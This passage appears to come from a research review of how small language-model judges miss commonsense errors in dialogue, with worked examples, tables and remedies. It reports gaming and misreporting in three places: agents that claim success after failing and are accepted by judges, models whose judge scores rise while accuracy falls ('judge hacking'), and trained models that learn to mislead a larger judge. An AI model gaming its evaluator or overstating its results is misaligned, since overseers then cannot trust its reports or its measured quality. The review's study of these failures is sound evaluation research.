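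*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, a 2026 comparison of judges, reports that more advanced prompts often didn't help smaller models. Its 7B Qwen judge had decent F1 scores but sometimes missed the main issue in its explanations.

### Leniency

A lenient judge might notice that Dana will find out and still accept B's reply. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by about three to one, and by two to one among the strongest judges. The judges relied far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they often accepted a failed attempt that ended with a claim of success.

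Leniency also depends on the prompt. When Laddha and colleagues told judges to give partial credit and overlook minor errors, Llama 3.1 8B lost 10% in accuracy because it began accepting wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Qwen3-14B hardly changed under any of the six personalities they tried. Not all models lean towards approval. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, a 2026 study of yes-or-no questions, found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no".

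AUC can show whether a judge misses errors because it is lenient or because it can't distinguish faulty replies from sound ones. Suppose a judge gives every sound reply a 5 and every faulty one a 4, and a developer flags only scores below 3. The judge's recall on errors is zero, but its AUC is 1, so the developer only needs to raise the threshold. If the judge can't distinguish the replies, its AUC is about 0.5 and no threshold will help.

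### Making the inference but not using it

Early work suggested that dialogue models didn't connect a reply with the commonsense that justified it. Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation*, collected explanations for replies in four sets of dialogues. One explanation was that a speaker is happy because a buyer has turned up for their house. The researchers then broke the logic of each explanation, for instance by swapping cause and effect, so that the buyer turned up because the speaker was happy.

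One test measured whether models gave a dialogue reply a higher probability after a valid explanation than after a broken one. They did so about 50 to 60% of the time, close to chance, whereas people almost always identified the valid explanation. BART-large, with about 400 million parameters, did no better than BART-base, with about 140 million, and further training on similar dialogues didn't help. Several models gave the reply about the same probability when the explanation was scrambled into nonsense. These models may have been ignoring the explanation altogether, in which case the test couldn't show whether they understood it.

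Later models can often state an inference when asked, but fail to apply it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone doesn't know an important fact. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it to the supermarket cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Llama 3.1 8B answered 88% of the knowledge questions correctly, but only 39% of those about what the person would do and 55% of those about whether the action was reasonable. Guessing would give 50% on each.

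Size helped with only some of this. Llama 3.1 405B predicted the person's action correctly 58% of the time, but correctly judged whether the action was reasonable only 10% of the time. It usually judged people like Mary unreasonable for not acting on something they couldn't have known. A judge that made this mistake could overlook that Dana doesn't know about the party, because the judge has that information itself.

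The high scores on the first question may exaggerate what small models know. In every story, the person is unaware of the fact, so a model that always answers "no" would get full marks. This might explain why the 1B version of Llama 3.2 scored 92% and the 3B version only 62%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for knowledge that small models have but don't use in their verdicts. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of models with 0.6B to 8B parameters as the models read solutions to mathematics and science problems. The classifiers predicted a much larger judge's scores better than the small models' written verdicts did. Part of this advantage could come from training the classifiers on the larger judge's scores.

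Haldar and colleagues allowed for this when they studied 27B judges. Their classifiers, trained on the judge's internal activity, matched expert ratings better than the judge's reported score did in seven of eight comparisons. A classifier trained in the same way on the judge's output did less well than one trained on its internal activity. Neither study shows that the judges use this internal information when they score, and neither tested dialogue.

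### A test that would separate the causes

A better test would use pairs of replies that differ only in whether they make sense. For the surprise party, the pair could be "Great, I'll ask Dana which cake to order" and "Great, I'll ask Marc which cake to order", where Marc is another guest who knows about the party. The replies match in length, tone and format, so none of these can give the sensible reply an advantage. The judge would see every pair in both orders, so a judge that chose purely by position would be right half the time.

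The judge would then choose between the replies under three conditions:

- It sees only the dialogue and the two replies.
- It also sees the needed inference: "Asking Dana about the cake would tell her about the party."
- It instead sees an irrelevant true sentence of the same length: "People usually cut a round cake into wedges with a knife."

In some pairs, the sentence with the inference should share more words with the sensible reply. Otherwise a judge could succeed just by avoiding the reply that mentions Dana. The figures in this table are invented.

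| Judge | Replies alone | With the inference | With the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Q | 58% | 60% | 59% |
| R | 58% | 84% | 83% |

Judge P improves by 26 points when given the inference but by only one when given the irrelevant sentence, so the gain came from the information rather than the longer prompt. With 400 pairs, each figure would have a margin of error of up to five points, so the one-point change is too small to distinguish from chance. The 16% of verdicts still wrong with the inference must have another cause, such as the order of the replies.

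Judge Q's problem is something other than weak commonsense, unless it ignores added sentences, as the 2021 models may have done. A simple way to check whether it read the added sentence would be to ask it to repeat it. Judge R improves with any extra sentence, perhaps because the addition changes how it reads the dialogue, so its improvement is not evidence of weak commonsense.

Even Judge P's result wouldn't show whether it lacked the inference or failed to use it, because supplying the inference would fix both problems. To tell these apart, the researcher would also have to ask the judge directly whether Dana would find out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Judge P gets 30% of such questions wrong and guesses on the corresponding pairs. Guessing already gets about half of those pairs right, so perfect verdicts on them would add only 15 points to its score. At least 11 of the 26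 points would have to come from inferences it could make but hadn't used. That failure would be the dialogue counterpart of the solve-to-judge gap.

The closest study, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), tested two small models and a 20B one on *SimpleToM*'s questions, with and without a reminder of what the person in the story knew. The table shows the percentage of questions the small models answered correctly.

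| Model | Question | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | What will the person do? | 28.9 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Was the action reasonable? | 26.2 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | What will the person do? | 50.7 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Was the action reasonable? | 74.0 | 85.4 |

Llama's predictions improved by 34 points, much as Judge P's verdicts did. The question of whether an action was reasonable is closer to a judge's task, and on it Llama gained only eight points and remained well below 50%. Even with the inference in the prompt, this model often failed to reach the right verdict.

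Saxena and colleagues list no method that adds an irrelevant sentence, so some of the gain could come from the longer prompt. Gu and colleagues provide a partial check with larger models. A general instruction to consider what people know and think left the accuracy of GPT-4o's predictions about the same, at 47% compared with 50% before. Reminding the model of its own answer about the person's knowledge raised accuracy to 83%. The content of the reminder therefore seems to matter, at least for GPT-4o.

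The two studies report very different accuracy for the same small model. Without a reminder, Qwen2.5-7B was right about whether an action was reasonable 23% of the time in Gu's study and 74% in Saxena's. This may be partly because Gu's models generated their answers, while Saxena and colleagues took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The gap of about 50 points is larger than any improvement the reminder produced in Saxena's study, so a test of a dialogue judge should collect verdicts the same way the judge will give them in use.

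## How do missed errors change rankings, averages and training?

A judge that misses errors can understate how often a chatbot fails, shrink the measured difference between two chatbots, or rank the worse one first. If developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, the training doesn't penalize the errors that the judge misses.

### What the judge reports

Suppose a share e of a chatbot's replies is faulty, and the judge has recall r and false alarm rate f. It flags r × e of the replies correctly and f × (1 − e) by mistake, so it reports an error rate of

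r × e + f × (1 − e)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same relationship in terms of accuracy. A judge with a recall (r) of 30% and a false alarm rate (f) of 10% reports an error rate of 14% for a chatbot whose true rate is 20%. It reports 11% for a chatbot whose true rate is 5%, because most of its flags are false alarms. The reported rate is too low when the true rate is above f/(1 − r + f), here 12.5%, and too high when it is below.

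For two chatbots that the judge assesses equally well, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives

(r − f) × (e_A − e_B)

The measured difference is therefore the true difference multiplied by r − f. With the same judge, true rates of 20% and 10% become 14% and 12%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from ten points to two, and a developer would need about 23 times as many replies to detect it as with a perfect judge. For yes-or-no verdicts, r − f equals 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.6 preserves a fifth of any difference.

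The formula uses one recall figure for all faults, which can be badly misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked conversations with a commercial agent handling transactions. The judge's recall was about 20%, but in one batch it reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. If it had an independent 20% chance of catching each defect, it would have missed all 23 less than 1% of the time. The recall figure counts patterns of defect, not individual turns, so a likely explanation is that the batch contained mostly patterns the judge couldn't detect.

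### How the worse chatbot can come first

If a judge catches some kinds of fault more often than others, its ranking of chatbots depends on which kinds each one makes. In an invented example, chatbot A often makes commonsense errors, such as offering to ask Dana about the cake for her own surprise party, and chatbot B often repeats itself. The judge catches 25% of commonsense errors and 90% of repetitions.

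| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense errors | 12% | 4% |
| Repetitions | 2% | 8% |
| True error rate | 14% | 12% |
| Commonsense errors caught | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Repetitions caught | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Reported error rate | 4.8% | 8.2% |

A is slightly worse than B, but the judge flags nearly twice as many errors in B's replies. The example assumes that no reply has both faults and that the judge never flags a sound reply. False alarms alone would not correct the order, because a 5% false alarm rate would add 4.3 points to A's reported error rate and 4.4 to B's.

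A moderately better judge would make the same mistake. A has eight percentage points more commonsense errors than B and six points fewer repetitions, so the judge ranks them correctly only if its recall on commonsense errors is more than three quarters of its recall on repetitions. With 90% recall on repetitions, it would need more than 67.5% on commonsense errors. At 60%, it would still rank A above B, reporting error rates of 9.0% for A and 9.6% for B.

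The recall figures are invented too, but the difference between them is plausible. In *Soda-Eval*, small judges mostly caught faults visible in the wording, and the 8B Llama judge at DSTC12 agreed with students more closely on repetition than on any other quality.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in real data where judges reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, but two large judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. The judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. For Gemma 3's answers, r − f was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. One of the judges was itself a Gemma model, so a preference for its own family can't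 explain Gemma 3's low scores.

In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the same judges put Gemma 3 about four points behind. The study shows that a judge's reliability can vary with the model it is judging, even on a single set of questions. But it used exam questions and judges far larger than 13B, so it doesn't show how often small judges reverse rankings of chatbots.

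### More replies and more votes

Collecting more replies reduces random variation, but the reported rates still settle at 4.8% and 8.2% rather than the true rates of 14% and 12%. In the example, the judge would wrongly rank A ahead about five times in six with 100 replies from each system, and about 99.9% of the time with 1,000 from each.

Another common remedy is to collect several verdicts on each reply and take the majority. If each verdict is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. But majority voting helps only when a single verdict is right more than half the time. If the judge catches commonsense errors 25% of the time, a majority of three independent verdicts would catch 16% of them and a majority of five 10%. With three verdicts, recall on repetitions would rise from 90% to 97%, and the reported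 rates would be 3.8% for A and 8.4% for B, further from the truth than with a single verdict.

Taking repeated votes from one model changes its accuracy very little, because the model tends to make the same mistake each time. Yang and colleagues sampled one, three and five votes from Qwen3 1.7B on the misleading pairs in LLMBar. Its accuracy was 0.463, 0.475 and 0.482, and the difference is well within the margin of error for a single vote. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the votes on each pair were either all right or all wrong.

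A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k votes with an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 5/4.8, or about 1.04, independent votes. At a correlation of 0.7, they are worth about 1.3. A developer could instead flag a reply if at least one of three votes is negative. If the votes were independent, this would raise recall on commonsense errors from 25% to 58%, but it would also produce more false alarms. Recall would barely improve with votes as highly correlated as Qwen3's.

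Yang and colleagues found that juries mixing models from different families still did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect with nine judges from seven families, most of them large commercial or open models. On one of the tests, AlphaNLI, where judges choose the more plausible of two explanations for an everyday situation, the nine judges were worth about 2.5 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the best single judge and a predicted 96.3% for nine independent judges of the same quality.

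In another of Kohli's tests, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors were nearly as correlated across model families (0.39) as within them (0.44). When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason before answering made their errors slightly more similar.

A panel can still be better than a judge chosen at random. Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of smaller models worked well, but Kohli notes that they compared panels with the average judge, not the best one. A developer can't tell which judge is best without some correct labels. But a panel won't catch an error that all its members miss.

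### Letting a judge decide which changes to keep

A wrong ranking does more damage when a developer acts on it automatically. Chen and colleagues tested this with a program that repeatedly revises an agent's written instructions and keeps a change only if the agent's score improves. In separate runs, the program made that decision using an answer key, a judge's scores or random choice. The researchers then measured the final agent's accuracy with the answer key.

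Before each run, the judge was tested on whether it scored right answers higher than wrong answers to the same question. It passed only if the whole confidence interval for its AUC was above 0.5. The table shows how often each method accepted changes that made the agent worse and rejected changes that improved it.

| Task | Decision by | Harmful changes accepted | Helpful changes rejected | Final accuracy |
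|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer key | 0% | 0% | 0.908 |
| Factual questions | Judge that passed | 0% | 44% | 0.825 |
| Factual questions | Judge that failed | 33% | 33% | 0.842 |
| Factual questions | Random choice | 33% | 50% | 0.875 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 0% | 0% | 0.363 |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 50% | 50% | 0.238 |
| Mathematics | Random choice | 25% | 25% | 0.350 |

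The judges that failed the screening accepted harmful changes in 33% and 50% of cases. The mathematics judge had an AUC of 0.425, so it tended to prefer wrong answers, and selecting changes by its scores left the agent clearly worse than accepting changes at random did.

The screening predicted the kind of mistake a judge would make better than it predicted the final result. On factual questions, the judge that passed accepted no harmful changes, but it rejected so many good ones that its agent finished slightly behind the failed judge's, and neither agent did better than random choice.

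The experiment was also very small, with three runs (seeds) per method on factual questions and two on mathematics, and Chen and colleagues call the results preliminary. Neither task was dialogue. A chatbot developer who used the judge in the A and B example to decide which changes to keep would face a similar risk, since a change that removed repetitions but added more commonsense errors could look like an improvement.

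### Filtering training data

Developers also use judges to remove bad replies from training data. If the judge in the example filters system A's replies, it removes a quarter of the commonsense errors and nine tenths of the repetitions, leaving 952 of every 1,000 replies. Repetitions fall from 2% of the data to 0.2%, but commonsense errors fall only from 12% to 9.5%. Checking the filtered data with the same judge wouldn't reveal the remaining errors, because a consistent judge would approve every reply again.

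Some developers repeat a cycle in which a model writes new data, a judge filters it, and the model trains on what remains. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied this cycle mathematically for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Filtering helps at first because it removes random error. Under their assumptions, however, the model moves closer to the filter's estimate each round, and eventually matches it if the amount of filtered data keeps growing. If that estimate is wrong, the model ends up with the same error, and more data reduces only the remaining random error.

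The proof doesn't cover language models, but a small image generator behaved similarly. It was trained on 500 handwritten digits and then on its own filtered output for 40 rounds. Strong filters improved the images quickly before progress stopped, while weak filters led to an early plateau or made the images worse. For dialogue, this suggests that repeated filtering by a small judge may remove the faults it recognises but leave the ones it misses.

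### Training on a judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same prompt, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. Suppose a chatbot writes eight replies about Dana's party, two of which offer to ask her about the cake. If the judge gives all eight a 5, no reply is above average, so training doesn't discourage those two. If the judge scores cheerful replies higher and those two are the most cheerful, training makes them more common. In general, training doesn't penalise an error that the judge misses, and it can make the error more common if it often appears with a trait that the judge scores highly.

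Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models (0.5B and 1.5B) on school mathematics, using scores from judges of 0.6B to 8B. The judges accepted more of the models' answers as training went on, but accuracy on new problems stayed about the same or fell. It fell most under the weaker judges. One accepted solution was neatly written and correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. When Wang trained the 1.5B model with correct answers instead of a judge, its accuracy rose by about five points, so the judges' scores had kept it from improving. The 0.5B model showed no clear gain with either method.

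Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on general instructions, which are closer to conversation, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained models of 4B to 8B on scores from judges of 1.7B to 14B. When the judges scored immediately, the models' scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from a much larger judge began to fall. When the judges reasoned first, the models got higher scores from the larger judge, but they got some of these by learning to mislead the larger judge. Both kinds of judge had agreed with the larger judge about equally well on a fixed test set, so the test did not predict how useful they would be for training.

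A missed error does not always spread beyond the example in which the judge missed it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training runs in which 7B and 8B models learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Most of the judges had 8B to 13B parameters. With a lenient 9B judge, the 8B model gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when an answer key supplied the scores. But the model mostly memorised the wrong answers that the judge had rewarded, and only about 9% of that effect carried over to new questions. The greater harm from leniency was that the model never learned when to say "I don't know".

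Mistakes about a whole category spread much further. The 8B model correctly answered twelve training questions about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but under a stricter threshold the 9B judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the other former capitals it had known, although it could still give nearly all of them when the researchers blocked "I don't know". Its overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the loss. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same damage, because the judges rejected many of the same answers.

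In dialogue, a judge that treated every attempt to keep a secret from Dana as dishonest might similarly teach a chatbot not to help with surprise parties. One that approved every reply that gave away a secret might teach the chatbot that such replies are fine. Yue and Vance tested neither possibility because their models gave only short answers. In one trial on a different task, the judges' rejections did not cluster in particular categories, so the researchers couldn't check whether the effect extends beyond factual questions.

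## What can supply the commonsense a small judge lacks?

No method tested so far reliably gives a small judge the commonsense it lacks. Some methods help a judge use what it already knows by having it answer a question before judging someone else's answer. Others bring in outside knowledge from a store of commonsense facts, a reference or a second model. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on questions with one right answer or on the general quality of replies. ACCENT, a 2023 method, does score commonsense in dialogue, but its scores agree only weakly with human ratings.

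### Answering before judging

Lin and colleagues proposed a remedy, which they call self-reference, for judges that can answer a question correctly but don't use that answer when judging. The judge first answers the question itself. The researchers then put its answer into its prompt as the reference and ask whether another model's answer is correct. This requires no help from a person or a stronger model.

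Self-reference raised the partial correlation between answering and judging by an average of 0.35. For Gemma 3 4B on MMLU-Pro, the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.41. Judges had often approved wrong answers to questions they could answer themselves, and the method helped most with these. On those answers, the 11 judges scored between 0.46 and 0.75 out of 1 with ordinary prompting, and between 0.78 and 0.97 with self-reference.

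Self-reference cannot help when the judge's own answer is wrong, because the reference is then wrong too. The judge will tend to reject right answers and approve wrong answers that repeat its mistake. Lin and colleagues found that verdicts on these questions got worse. On MMLU-Pro, self-reference beat ordinary prompting only for judges that answered more than half the questions correctly, and the researchers expect that threshold to differ elsewhere. A higher correlation doesn't always mean better judging, because it also rises when a judge becomes more consistently wrong about the questions it can't answer.

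The judge in Chen's theory works in the same way, so the theory can show what self-reference might do to a lenient judge. The judge in the earlier example flags 75 of 250 faulty replies and 8 of 750 sound ones, with an AUC of 0.64. If it first answered a yes-or-no question about the inference that each reply depends on, got 70% of these questions right, and always followed its answer, it would flag 175 of the faulty replies but also 225 of the sound ones. Its AUC would rise to 0.70, but its wrong verdicts would increase from 183 to 300. If it got only 60% of the questions right, its AUC would fall from 0.64 to 0.60.

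In dialogue, it isn't obvious what the judge should answer first, but a useful reference would be its answer to a question about the situation, such as whether Dana will find out if B asks her about the cake. Gu's team got good results when it similarly reminded GPT-4o of its own answer about what a person knew. The judge's own reply to A would be a less useful reference. It might be "What time should we arrive?", which differs from B's faulty offer but also from most good replies.

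However, someone has to choose the question, and "Will Dana find out?" already points to the fault. Asking "Who would know what after this reply?" about every dialogue would reveal less about the fault, but it wouldn't help with the hair stylist's mistake. Lin and colleagues tested only single-turn questions, so the effect on dialogue is unknown.

### Training a judge to solve the problem

Sun and colleagues built the same idea into training with S2J (Solve-to-Judge). The judge receives a problem and two answers, writes its own solution, and then chooses the better answer. The reward is 0.5 for a correct solution plus 0.5 for a correct choice, so reinforcement learning trains the judge to solve the problem properly even though its final output is a verdict.

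A program can check a mathematics solution but can't judge creative writing, so for tasks like creative writing, a separate 8B model scores the two given answers and the judge's own. The judge gets the 0.5 reward for solving if its answer's score is closer to the score of the answer people preferred than to the score of the other. For example, if the preferred answer scores 8, the other 3 and the judge's own 6, the judge gets the reward because 6 is closer to 8 than to 3.

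If the scoring model ranks the two given answers in the wrong order, the judge gets no reward for solving. This sensibly avoids relying on a bad score, but it could make commonsense harder to learn. If the 8B model scored B's cheerful offer above a sensible reply, the judge would get no reward for producing a better reply itself, though it could still get 0.5 for choosing correctly.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 pairs of answers drawn from mathematics, knowledge questions and human preferences. Its average accuracy on four tests of judging rose from about 67% to 72.7%. Other trained judges based on 7B Qwen models averaged between 66.0% and 71.3%, and those with published training sizes used 40,000 to 112,000 pairs. Sun and colleagues' judge still misjudged answers to about a fifth of the problems it could solve.

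The researchers also tried each half of the reward separately.

| Reward | Accuracy on questions with right answers | Accuracy on human preferences | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 60.4% | 37.3% |
| Solving only | 53.4% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Judging only | 62.5% | 62.7% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 64.3% | 21.1% |

Rewarding the judge only for solving problems made it worse on every measure, so practice at solving did not carry over to judging. Adding the solving reward to the judging reward helped, but by only 1.6 points on human preferences, the measure closest to conversation. The choice of training data affected the preference score more. A version trained only on mathematics scored 54.7%, below the untrained model.

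S2J mainly addresses a failure to use knowledge. It could teach commonsense if the training problems required it, for example by asking the model whether Dana would find out and checking its answer, but Sun and colleagues included no such problems. Fine-tuning on *Soda-Eval* is closer to the task, though much of its benefit did not carry over to other dialogues.

### Looking facts up in a commonsense knowledge base

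A database could supply inferences that a small judge lacks. *ACCENT* (Ghazarian, Shao and colleagues, 2023) uses ATOMIC 2020, a large collection of everyday facts about events (for example, that someone who runs out of steam probably feels tired). ACCENT checks whether the events in a reply are related in ways that fit these facts, and it does not need a reference reply.

The method first breaks the dialogue into triples, each made up of an event, a relation and a second event. A T5 model with 223 million parameters looks for 12 relations, including what a person intends, what must happen beforehand, how someone else reacts and what could prevent an event. Both events can come from the reply, or one can come from the turn before it. For B's reply, a plausible triple is:

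(PersonX asks PersonY which cake PersonY wants, intent, PersonX plans a party)

ACCENT then gives the first event and the relation to COMET, a language model trained on the knowledge base, which writes ten likely second events. For this triple, they might include "to buy a cake" and "to throw a party". Another model turns each phrase into a list of numbers and measures its similarity to the triple's own second event. The highest similarity is the triple's score, and the reply's score is the average over its triples. If "to throw a party" had the highest similarity, at 0.8, and there were no other triples, B's reply would score 0.8. A reply with no triples gets 0.5.

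That would be a high score for a bad reply. Neither speaker mentions that Dana would find out, so the T5 model can't extract it as an event. It might instead extract a triple in which B's question prevents A's surprise party. COMET may well contain the knowledge that a surprise fails if the guest finds out, but a match with that knowledge would raise the reply's score, because ACCENT treats agreement with the knowledge base as a sign of good sense.

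ACCENT works better when the reply itself contains an odd connection. In one of the paper's examples, someone mentions having had an accident, and the chatbot replies that it likes to call this the most beautiful thing. ACCENT gave the reply 0.23, close to the human rating of 0.27. It didn't need to infer an unstated consequence, because wanting to call an accident beautiful is already a strange reaction.

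Ghazarian and colleagues tested the method on 100 replies from older chatbots to conversations between people. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.30 with human ratings of event commonsense, but with only 100 replies, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.5. On another 100 replies, from conversations between people and chatbots, the correlation was 0.22. The best competing measure reached 0.17 on the first set and 0.16 on the second.

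When people extracted the triples from the first set, the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.42, so extraction errors explain part of the weak correlation. Human ratings were also noisy, as one person's ratings had a correlation of only 0.58 with the average of the others'. The correlation fell to 0.19 without triples that link the earlier turn to the reply.

In later work, *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, Estecha-Garitagoitia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the extraction of triples and instead prompted a large model to identify each kind of commonsense relation in a dialogue turn. They describe their results as promising but preliminary. Prompting avoids extraction errors, but the commonsense comes from the model rather than a database, so a small judge using the same prompts would gain no new knowledge.

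COMET is still used in writing replies. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) uses it to infer what a speaker may be feeling or wanting. The paper's four automatic measures cover how predictable human-written replies are, how well emotions are recognized and how varied the wording is, so a reply could do well on all of them and still make no sense.

### Giving the judge an answer key

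Reference answers can make a large difference when a question has one correct answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested this in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, using 755 questions about perovskites, a class of materials used in solar cells. Some were about a single device's efficiency, others about the median for a large group. The researchers computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices.

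Six systems based on Qwen3-14B answered the questions. Two small judges and Claude Opus 5.5, a large commercial model, then assessed the answers in three conditions. In the first, they received only the question and the answer. In the second, they also received the passages the system had retrieved and any database queries it had run. In the third, they received the correct answer and a rule for how closely an answer had to match it. The AUC figures here are derived from the published error rates.

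| Judge | Also shown | Recall on errors | False alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | nothing | 42% | 22% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | retrieved material | 74% | 45% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | correct answer | 83% | 7% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-14B | nothing | 54% | 41% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | retrieved material | 70% | 41% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | correct answer | 90% | 17% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | nothing | 89% | 31% | 0.79 |
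| Claude Opus 5.5 | retrieved material | 91% | 33% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | correct answer | 99.9% | 2% | 0.99 |

Without the answer key, the small judges were only slightly better than guessing. Both gave first place to the system that retrieved nothing, although it was the worst of the six, with 4.2% of its answers right. Qwen3-8B accepted 91% of that system's wrong answers. The system had to answer from memory, so the judges were apparently approving plausible guesses. The 14B judge was also the model that wrote the answers, which may have made shared mistakes more common.

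For dialogue, this suggests only that a small judge without the knowledge to check a reply may approve it because it sounds right, as B's offer to ask about the cake does. The study's error rates do not apply to dialogue. Nobody could know the median efficiency of hundreds of solar cells without looking it up, whereas a 7B model may already know that a guest of honour must not hear about a surprise party. The study does not measure how often a small judge lacks a piece of commonsense.

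The benefit of the answer key is also hard to reproduce in dialogue. A median has one correct value, so the judge only has to compare two numbers. Even then, Qwen3-8B accepted 17% of wrong answers; it may have misread the key or relied on its own knowledge instead. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines how a judge's knowledge can cause wrong verdicts even when it has a reference.

A good reply in a conversation can differ completely from the reference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) suggests that a reference can even hinder a judge. References helped judges on single-answer questions, but on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary cancelled most of the benefit of showing the judge the original article. One explanation is that the judge compared the two summaries and relied less on the article. A dialogue judge that did the same with a reference reply might overlook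 the word "surprise" in A's turn.

A better reference for dialogue might be a requirement, such as "Dana must not hear about the party before Friday." Many good replies could meet it, and the judge would no longer have to infer it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* provides some indirect support. When a judge was shown a user's request but not the constraints on the answer, its feedback made a system's answers worse at following instructions than before.

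Writing requirements is practical for a fixed set of test dialogues, because the same requirements can be reused for every chatbot. In a live chat, another model would have to write them. A requirement also covers only the faults its writer thought of. For example, a judge given the requirement about Dana could still approve a suggestion to hold the party last Tuesday.

### Joining a small model to a large one

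Two related methods use a much smaller model than the judges discussed so far. In *SLIDE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) combined a large commercial model with a version of DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model that turns text into numbers but does not generate text. They trained the DistilBERT model on DailyDialog++, a collection of everyday conversations. Each of its 9,259 training contexts comes with five good replies and five bad ones that share words with the context but don't fit.

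Training moves good replies closer to their context in the model's numerical representation and pushes bad ones away. To score a new reply, the small model measures the reply's distance from the context, on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimates the probability that the reply is good. The reply's score is 1 − distance + probability. A reply with a distance of 0.2 and a probability of 0.9 scores 1.7, and one with a distance of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1 scores 0.3.

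SLIDE uses the small model's score if it is at least 0.5. If it is lower, SLIDE uses the large model's score when that is also below 0.5, and averages the two scores when it isn't. The rule reflects how the models did when they sorted DailyDialog++ replies into good and bad. The small model was right 91.05% of the time, compared with 88.91% for GPT-4. It accepted 92% of the good replies, while GPT-4 accepted 80%. GPT-4 rejected more of the bad replies, 97% compared with the small model's 90%.

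The rule could fail on B's reply. Most of the bad replies in training change the subject. For example, a teacher says they enjoy having someone's daughter in class, and the reply is about enjoying jazz. B's reply stays on the party, so the small model could easily score it above 0.5. SLIDE would then ignore the large model's score, even if that score reflected the fact that Dana would find out.

*DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced this rule with two adjustments, one before the large model gives its verdict and one after. First, the large model's prompt includes the small model's results and information about how accurate each model tends to be. The large model then scores the reply and rates how much the small model influenced its judgement. Afterwards, DRE raises or lowers the score using the small model's output and, according to the paper, the influence rating.

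Both papers compared the methods with human ratings of 600 replies from each of three collections. The table shows rank correlations.

| Judge | DailyDialog++ | PersonaChat | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| SLIDE with GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| DRE with GPT-3.5 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
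| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| DRE with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

SLIDE improved on GPT-4 for DailyDialog++ but did slightly worse on the other two collections. GPT-4 had written replies for those two, which may have helped it as a judge. DRE improved every large model it was tested with, but the small model alone was often nearly as good as DRE. With GPT-3.5, DRE added only 0.02 to 0.04 to the small model's correlations. With Llama 3.3 70B, DRE did worse than the small model on two of the three collections. Much of the apparent benefit of combining models therefore comes from the small model's training.

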